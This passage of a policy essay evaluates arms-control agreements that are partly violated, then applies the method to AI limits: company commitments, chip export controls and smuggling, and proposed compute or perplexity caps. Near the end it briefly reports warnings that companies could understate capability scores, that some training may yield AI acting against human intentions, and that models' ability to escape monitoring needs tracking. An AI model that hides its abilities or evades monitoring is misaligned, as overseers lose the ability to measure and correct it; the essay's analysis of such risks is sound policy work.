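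SIPRI calls this approach "legalistic" and tests based on military significance "substantive". Legalists think that even a trivial breach shows whether the other side is trustworthy, and that a state which ignores small breaches loses credibility when it objects to large ones. SIPRI also describes a "metaphysical" school, which suspects cheating whatever the evidence because nobody finds a weapon that the other side has successfully hidden. No treaty could satisfy this school, since inspectors cannot prove that nothing is hidden.

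A strict standard produces false alarms, because a government that must judge every minor irregularity will misjudge some. In 1987 American agencies split three to three over whether Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded an agreed size, according to Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department. Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site.

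A standard that is too lenient leads to the opposite error, discounting real violations. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* says White House reports alleged seven Soviet violations in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986. It cites a 1988 study that found all but one of the allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. But at least two, about the Krasnoyarsk radar and biological weapons, later proved right, so the study must have discounted at least one real violation, possibly the worst of the Cold War.

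The claim that unresolved cheating prevents new agreements doesn't fit the record very well. Reagan signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union in December 1987 while still accusing it of breaking the ABM Treaty. An article in War on the Rocks lists the belief that past cheating must be settled first as one of the assumptions that hold back new thinking about arms control.

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker offered a sensible compromise. He kept Nitze's test for START, but added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. The United States could then respond to a series of small breaches with questions and closer monitoring, without ending the treaty.

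That year the Senate asked for a comparison of the military significance of Soviet violations and Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, who had worked on the request as a Senate staff member, thought the government's reply was poor. It had four pages on violations of the INF Treaty and a fifth of a page on everything the Soviet Union had done to comply with it.

Most of those violations were procedural. For example, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers when they should have moved them separately, and for ten days Soviet officials refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The most serious charge concerned 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. These equalled only about 4 per cent of the 1,846 missiles that it destroyed. Hafemeister seems right that none of the procedural breaches was militarily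 significant.

### When harm grows with quantity

With most conventional weapons, each extra one adds a little harm. Suppose two countries would have 200 tanks each without a treaty, and the treaty limits each to 100. If both build 120, they are 20 per cent over the limit, but each still faces 80 fewer tanks than without the treaty, so they have kept four-fifths of the benefit.

A breach also matters more when the agreement permits fewer weapons. Fifty hidden missiles add 5 per cent to a permitted force of 1,000 and 50 per cent to one of 100. If every other state has given up its missiles, the state hiding fifty has a monopoly. *Verifying START* argues that only large-scale cheating would matter, because both sides would keep large forces. Bunn similarly thought that a small hidden stock of nuclear artillery would bring little advantage while other nuclear weapons remained.

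SIPRI gives an example of how alarming this argument can sound. Under one proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives, a treaty would count as verifiable if inspectors could detect hidden production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That is only 1 per cent a year, but it would provide enough material for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown predicted that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

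A country that cheated would still have to secretly turn the nuclear material into weapons and find missiles or aircraft to carry them. When the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, an extra 1,000 might not have changed much. But if they had cut their forces to 1,000 warheads each, a country could have used the same gap in verification to hide enough material every year for a second arsenal of that size.

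### When one success is enough for disaster

If a single release of an engineered germ could start a pandemic, the first hidden stock creates most of the danger and the tenth adds little. Brown's double bind no longer holds, because a laboratory can be small enough to hide and still be large enough to matter. Nitze's test also becomes much harder to pass, because the victim may have no time to respond between discovering the violation and the disaster.

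*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) explains that many treaties can rely on the victims of a breach to report it. For example, governments file complaints when another country breaks world trade rules. A hidden stock of germs harms nobody until it leaks or somebody uses it, so until then there are no victims to report it.

In the worst case, one breach removes the whole benefit. Suppose ten countries hold equal stocks of a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and one of them is certain to use it. If the other nine disarm under an agreement, 90 per cent of the stocks are eliminated, but none of the harm is prevented because the tenth country still uses its weapon. This could happen in practice because a government that intends to use a weapon has a strong reason to hide it.

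More often, no government is certain to cause a catastrophe, and an agreement can help by reducing the chance of one each year. Suppose ten programmes together create a 5 per cent annual chance of catastrophe through accident, theft or deliberate use. An agreement ends nine of them, but the tenth continues in secret and carries a 1 per cent annual risk. If the annual risk is p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The effectiveness score in the table treats zero risk as the best possible outcome.

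| Period | Chance of catastrophe without the agreement | Chance with one hidden programme | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 1% | 0.80 |
| 10 years | 40% | 10% | 0.76 |
| 50 years | 92% | 39% | 0.57 |
| 100 years | 99% | 63% | 0.36 |

In any single year, the agreement removes four-fifths of the danger despite the breach. The breach matters more the longer it lasts, and over a century catastrophe is still more likely than not. But the average wait for a catastrophe has risen from 20 years to 100, which is very valuable if people use the time to develop a vaccine or find the hidden programme.

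These are the agreements that most need strict inspection, but AMC Insights (2026) finds only a partial link between a weapon's risk and the strength of its verification. Inspection alone wouldn't be enough. George Perkovich and James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010) about abolishing nuclear weapons, argued that even perfect verification would not solve the problem of deterring and defeating a state that broke the ban.

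### When only one side complies

Dai notes that a state that has signed an agreement may be tempted to shirk its own duties while it benefits from everyone else's restraint. The honest party can then become less safe even though the total number of weapons falls. Suppose countries A and B would each have 200 missiles without an agreement, and each would need to fire two missiles to destroy one of the other's on the ground. They agree to a limit of 50 each, but B secretly builds 100. B could now destroy all of A's missiles in a first strike, whereas without the agreement 100 of A's missiles would have survived.

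| | A's missiles | B's missiles | Total | A's missiles left if B fires everything first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 200 | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| Both comply | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| B cheats | 50 | 100 | 150 | 0 |

Even with the cheating, there are 250 fewer missiles than there would have been without the agreement, which gives an effectiveness score of 0.83. But B can now disarm A in a single strike, which it could not have done otherwise. A might well have been safer if it had not signed.

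A has also gained, because it would face 100 missiles rather than 200 in a war and has saved the cost of 150. The danger also depends on where A keeps its missiles. If 20 are on submarines that B cannot find, A can still retaliate however many missiles B builds.

People's views on small breaches often follow from their views on nuclear strategy. SIPRI finds that those who think nuclear weapons are useful only for deterring other nuclear weapons can accept quite large imbalances, as long as both sides can retaliate. Those who think superiority helps a state coerce others worry about much smaller imbalances. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, for example, argues that Soviet violations were often militarily significant, and names the SS-25, a new long-range missile, among the most serious.

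The agreement caused the gap between A and B only if A would have built more without it. Suppose A's parliament would have paid for only 50 missiles anyway, as the American Congress long refused to pay for the fleet that the naval treaties allowed. Then A would have been worse off without the agreement, because it would have faced 200 missiles with its 50, rather than 100.

Careful design can also limit the risk to the party that complies. Ranger wanted the United States to halt its reductions under the INF Treaty at any stage if the president or the Senate found that the Soviet Union was not complying. Staying in a violated treaty may also help the compliant party. A speaker at a U.S. Congress hearing argued that the United States could expose, counter and reverse Russia's violations more easily inside the INF Treaty than outside it. That argument is strongest for treaties with active inspections.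 According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), the INF Treaty became vulnerable to violation once its inspections had ended.

### Do agreements lull the honest side?

Critics also claim that agreements lull compliant states into neglecting the defences they are still allowed to have. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, argues that the United States cut its nuclear forces under various treaties but often failed to modernise the weapons it kept, while Moscow improved its own forces and evaded or broke the limits. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, similarly points out that the United States almost completely stopped modernising its nuclear forces after the Cold War and has observed a nuclear test ban that its Senate refused to approve, and she says that no adversary reciprocated.

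The neglect may be real, but treaties didn't necessarily cause it. Dodge herself attributes large Western military cuts after the Cold War to the hope that trade would make Russia and China more liberal. A country that thinks its main enemy has disappeared will probably spend less on weapons with or without a treaty. In the foreword to Dodge's paper, Keith Payne quotes the strategist Colin Gray: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" If better relations produce arms agreements, as Gray thought, they may also produce the low military budgets that critics blame on the agreements.

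Other evidence suggests that agreements can increase military spending. *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) used historical cases to test common claims about arms control, including the claim that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence. *Foreign Affairs* summarised the book's evidence on that claim as "quite the contrary". The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had an interest in the answer, commissioned the work. The finding is still plausible because presidents need senators' votes to ratify treaties, and sceptical senators can demand new military programmes in return.

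Ranger, who was very critical of American arms control, describes two such cases:

- **The 1963 test ban.** Senator Henry Jackson persuaded the Senate Armed Services Committee to support a ban on all but underground nuclear tests only if the government carried out four safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed. Government agencies then had to report on them every year.
- **The 1936 naval treaty.** Congress authorised new battleships on condition that another signatory began replacing its own first. President Roosevelt decided that this had happened, and the United States built two.

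Bunn, who supported arms control, also conceded that governments often use negotiations to justify new weapons as bargaining chips. But he hoped that further agreements would lead to much lower military spending, and cited an estimate that the American defence budget could fall by nearly half by 2000. Saving money is one purpose of arms control, so a smaller budget shows that an agreement has lulled a state only if the agreement led it to cut more than the reduced threat justified. The slow naval building of the 1920s is a more plausible example of lulling than the cuts of the 1990s, because Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap.

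There is better evidence that agreements can make officials reluctant to see violations. The British officers who accepted Germany's figures for the Bismarck are one example. In February 1988, while the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, the New York City Tribune reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pentagon leaders had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet SS-20 force. But officials can also be too eager to find violations, as Reagan's mistaken charge about Soviet nuclear tests suggests.

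### Comparing the historical breaches

The naval, biological and missile breaches differed most in how much time they left for a response. The United States announced in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, almost nine years after the convention took effect (Reagan Library, 1984). Proof took several more years.

| Breach | How harm grows | Was there time to respond? | Who was exposed? | What happened to the benefit? |
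|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight warships | With quantity | Yes, though Britain did not use it | Navies that kept to the limits, slightly | Most of it probably survived |
| Soviet biological weapons | One success could be enough | No | All the compliant parties, though some had nuclear weapons to deter an attack | The convention gave little protection against the Soviet Union but may have restrained others |
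| Krasnoyarsk radar | With quantity | Yes, because the radar never worked | Nobody, in military terms | It survived |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | With quantity | Yes | Mainly America's European allies | Most of what remained survived until the treaty ended |

Only the Soviet biological programme clearly failed Nitze's test. The 9M729 probably passed it, since the United States raised the matter more than three years before Russia deployed the missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States considered new land-based and sea-launched missiles in response. The INF Treaty still collapsed, though the breach was not the only cause, because China's missiles also gave the United States a reason to leave. Of these cases, the 9M729 best supports Reagan's view that a breach can destroy an agreement without changing the military balance.

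## How do existing limits on AI score when measured this way?

Limits on AI have a much shorter record than limits on warships or missiles, but two have left enough evidence to test: promises that AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024, and American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Neither is an arms agreement, because the promises came from companies and the United States imposed the controls without China's consent. But companies have fallen short of their promises and smugglers have evaded the controls, so in both cases we can ask whether an imperfectly kept limit changed anything.

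### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models could and couldn't do, and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House created no way of checking whether they did.

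Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

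The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. The 17 per cent figure fits the individual scores, since three companies scored two-thirds and the other two above zero can have scored at most a third each.

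These scores measure published evidence, which is only a rough guide to conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons to keep the details secret. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the 16 companies made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there.

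Even a perfect compliance score could not show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every company met the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues note the market clearly rewards. They also found that the first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. They suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, so they may have been the companies that cared most about safety.

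A score from before the signing would help show how much the commitments changed. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators at the end of 2024. If it had already met 20 of them in June 2023, the commitments could account for at most five, unless OpenAI would otherwise have abandoned some of its earlier practices. Its compliance score would still be 83 per cent, but its effectiveness score would be no more than (25 − 20) / (30 − 20), or 0.5. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they changed because of it.

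An effect of the commitments should be easiest to see in the indicators that companies profit little from meeting. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Government pressure is more likely to have caused those agreements than a product announcement, though the government could have applied that pressure without the commitments. The commitments may also have had effects that no company score would include. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by the news site Transformer, several people said the commitments were a good first step because they let policymakers see possible rules in action before writing laws.

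### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

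According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, four more companies joined later and twelve signatories had published frameworks. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no framework: the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, plus Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM and Samsung had each published something narrower. So, well after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60 per cent, had fully met the part of the promise that is easiest to check.

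But companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there cannot have produced all twelve. If three companies would have published a framework without the pledge, it produced nine, and its effectiveness score is (12 − 3) / (20 − 3), or 0.53. If nine would have published anyway, it produced three and the score falls to 0.27. Publication dates could narrow this range, because the pledge is more likely to have influenced a framework that appeared just before the French summit than one from 2023.

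The number of frameworks is also weak evidence of how much the pledge requires. Each company chooses its own threshold, so it can comply by picking one it doesn't expect to reach, or by raising it whenever a model gets close. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found the same problem in shallow treaties. If a company held back a model because of its framework, that would be stronger evidence, but outsiders would struggle to find out about such a decision.

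### A limit that one side imposed

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China never promised to do without these chips, and selling smuggled ones isn't illegal there. The controls therefore can't show whether states keep agreements about AI. They are useful here only because they limit AI, people have evaded them on a large scale, and there is a lot of data about them.

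Washington has also changed the limit repeatedly. It tightened the controls in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July 2025. It has also relaxed its licence review for the more powerful H200, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. One condition is that the computing power exported must not exceed half of what goes to American customers. Even if every exporter had obeyed the rules, China would therefore have received very different amounts of computing power in different years.

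### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Researchers usually measure compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. It is 90 per cent confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

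The range is so wide because most smuggling probably never comes to light. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing, including servers worth $2.5 billion in a case against employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro. Epoch AI assumed that investigators discover about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. After discounting doubtful allegations and chips that may never have reached China, it got a median estimate of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling.

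Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Their median estimate is that these chips made up 10 per cent of the AI training compute China acquired that year. They concluded that smuggling on this scale "significantly undermines" the controls. That judgement is fair if the standard is full compliance, but it leaves open how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

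Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allowed. This loophole may now matter more than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on figures in the South China Morning Post, puts this remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

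The month after that forecast, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls (BIS 2026). It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

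The forecast of 2.8 million could serve as a no-rule baseline because it predates the rule. If Chinese companies rent far less than that at the end of 2027, the rule probably had an effect, though the forecast might have been too high.

### How much compute did the controls prevent?

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers could use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips the buildings held. They concluded that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data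 centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Comparing two sites could mislead, because China might spread its chips over more places. The gap between the two countries is narrower than the gap between the sites, but still large. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself.

Cottier and Bye blame the export controls for Huawei's inferior chips, and there is good evidence that Huawei cannot fill the gap alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. One of its main shortages is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much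 compute as Nvidia.

Chinese companies also wanted the American chips, and bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 restriction. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

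But part of the gap would exist without any controls, because American companies have far more money. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese government has also limited purchases itself, restricting imports of the H20 chip when Washington allowed sales again in July 2025.

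The table shows three baselines for the end of 2025, based on these arguments. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total and would have had about 1.3 million without smuggling. The score uses the lower number as the optimum because it measures success from Washington's point of view.

| Assumption about a world without the controls | China's compute (H100-equivalents) | Compute prevented despite smuggling | Effectiveness score | Delay if China's compute doubles every year |
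|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and Chinese import policy would have held it to the same level | 2.0 million | 0 | 0 | None |
| The national gap would have matched the gap in spending between Alibaba and Microsoft | 3.2 million | 1.2 million | 0.63 | 8 months |
| China would have bought three million more chips like the H200 | 5.0 million | 3.0 million | 0.81 | 16 months |

The middle row assumes that the United States would have had 4.5 times as much compute as China, which is the ratio of Microsoft's 2025 spending to Alibaba's average yearly spending. This may be too cautious, because Alibaba made its plans when it could not freely buy the best chips and might otherwise have spent more. The top row is hard to believe, because smugglers would not have gone to such trouble to supply chips that few people wanted. The bottom row is probably too high for 2025, because it includes sales proposed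 for 2026.

The controls therefore probably did reduce the compute inside China, even though smugglers supplied a third of it. Rented chips make the effect smaller. If Chinese companies rented a million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 mainly because they couldn't import them, the rentals would offset most of the reduction in the middle row, although the dates don't quite match.

### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

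Some observers think the controls will end up strengthening China. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, describes growing use of models that need less compute. Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train new ones. This shift could eventually put China at the centre of AI development.

Huawei has grown, and Cottier and Bye report that it had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents of compute, roughly as much as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Turning to domestic chips is the same kind of substitution as the move from battleships to cruisers. But the controls aren't the only cause of Huawei's growth, because China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom.

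The controls would have increased China's total compute only if they stimulated more Chinese production than they took away in imports. This is very unlikely so far, given how little Huawei produces compared with Nvidia, but it is more plausible for the 2030s. Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking circuits on top of one another, though Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei's first AI chip of this kind until 2030.

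### Compute or months?

The controls look less effective if we judge them by the quality of Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. But a small difference in score can take months to close. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

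Even the gap in months depends on how it is defined. Suppose American models scored 100 points in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scored 105 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beat, and three months if measured from the July model, which still outscores it. If American progress was steady, the frontier passed 105 points in April, so the gap is six months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* favours this last method because companies release models at irregular intervals.

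None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it has no period without controls to compare against. Chinese companies can also narrow the gap without more chips, by designing more efficient models or by training on the outputs of American ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says three American resources kept Chinese companies so close: those outputs, smuggled chips and rented chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months and attributes it partly to revenue and talent. He notes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because it has more compute, so the controls may also explain some of the difference in talent.

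The right measure depends on what the controls are for. If Washington wants to keep advanced chips out of China, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a serious failure. If it wants to delay a particular dangerous ability, such as a new way of attacking computer networks, a seven-month lead may be valuable only if defenders can use the time. But two countries with equally good models can still differ greatly in how many copies they run. Parrack (2026) therefore argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is its compute, about nine times China's, which lets it run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers at once. On that view, the controls could be working well even if Chinese models were only weeks behind.

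## How could a future AI agreement be judged if some parties evade it?

No treaty yet limits how capable AI can become, though several groups have proposed such limits. Company promises and chip controls are therefore only indirect evidence of how such a treaty would fare. Historians have to work out from old plans and budgets what navies would have built without the Washington treaty, but negotiators of an AI agreement could collect the equivalent evidence before its limits begin.

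### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American research group wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much. Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.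 Even at full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ceiling.

The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the threshold for monitoring groups of chips would have to fall by two-thirds each year, and after three years it would be smaller than one H100. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

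Earlier proposals concentrated on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a worldwide ceiling, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) suggests that an international agency could lower such a ceiling to compensate for better algorithms.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the treaties he surveyed, which include the Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, defined a level of success at which the treaty would end. For a compute cap, he recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising them. A party could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. By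 comparison, Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a weaker agreement under which the United States and China could each train models of any size, but would have to declare training runs above a threshold in advance and let the other side monitor them. Because its purpose would be to reduce surprise, the agreement could fully succeed without preventing any model from being trained. An analyst would have to estimate how much later each government would have learned of the other's advances without the agreement.

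### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies share limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had already proposed perplexity as a shared measure.

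A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems through rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his main example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, 149 to 137, so a limit on perplexity would have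 stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also warned that companies could make their scores look worse without weakening their models. He warned too that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against human intentions. That shift would be another case of substitution. He would also track each model's overall ability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

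Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers an estimate of how large the substitution might be. It covers 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best models gained 13.3 points a year on a general index of ability. Comparing models with the same perplexity, Ivanov estimated a gain of 6.9 points a year. If this pattern held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, even with perfect compliance. The effectiveness score would be 0.48 if the goal were to stop progress and 0.96 if the goal were to halve its speed. Ivanov is not sure that the pattern would hold, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

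### What would happen to a violator

| Proposal | What would count as a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above the ceiling, unapproved training above the lower threshold, unmonitored chips or forbidden research | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disruption of the project if necessary |
| Finke's scenario | Training above a compute cap | Mainly damage to the violator's reputation |
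| Daley | A large training run that a party did not declare | Penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or loss of access to markets |
| OpenAI | Passing a shared limit without adequate safeguards | Not specified |

OpenAI has not named a first limit or anyone to check that companies keep to it. Until someone names both, nobody can calculate a compliance gap for its proposal.

Scher and colleagues take the strictest approach: they would presume that unauthorised development beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. Their draft includes a process for settling disputes, to prevent unnecessary action against a party. This process would be needed because an attack on a data centre would be much harder to undo than a mistaken accusation like Reagan's about Soviet nuclear tests.

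Finke deliberately assumes that the parties could not shut down one another's AI projects. He thinks a state would then comply mainly to protect its reputation, which would matter most if the state expected to keep gaining from trade. Daley wants the parties to decide beforehand which breaches are significant. This would make it harder for a government to excuse a violation for the sake of good relations, as Britain did with the overweight Italian cruiser, or to exaggerate one to justify a withdrawal it already wanted.

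### What to record before the limits begin

To estimate an agreement's effect later, an analyst will need records of what the parties were doing and planning before it influenced them. These records should start before serious negotiations, because companies that expect a cap might rush to train large models first. Four kinds of records would be especially useful.

**Trends in compute and capability.** OpenAI and Anthropic have published how their pretraining scores changed over time, which gives a baseline for later comparison. Records of how companies use their chips would add a great deal. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project,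 a forecasting group, wants the reports mainly so that companies can prove they are slowing down. If the reports began a year or two before a limit took effect, they would also show how the companies used compute without one.

Signed contracts for chips, buildings and electricity are better evidence of a company's plans than announcements, which companies can inflate to improve their bargaining position. But even honest plans may go out of date faster than naval programmes did. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for the largest class of AI data centre is 12 months, whereas a battleship took years.

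Forecasters could publish dated predictions of what will happen with and without the agreement. A government could not claim years later that everyone had expected far more. Some forecasts of this kind already exist for a rule suggested by Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to develop its successors.

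| Policy | Forecast | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Lifland | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| Waiting period of 60 days | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has promised to try | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
| Cap of 15 per cent on the share of compute used to make AI more capable | Larsen and Dean | About a year until AI begins to improve itself very rapidly |

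These forecasts come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). They are not fully independent, because Lifland, Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. A useful register would include forecasters who use different models and some who expect AI progress to slow down anyway.

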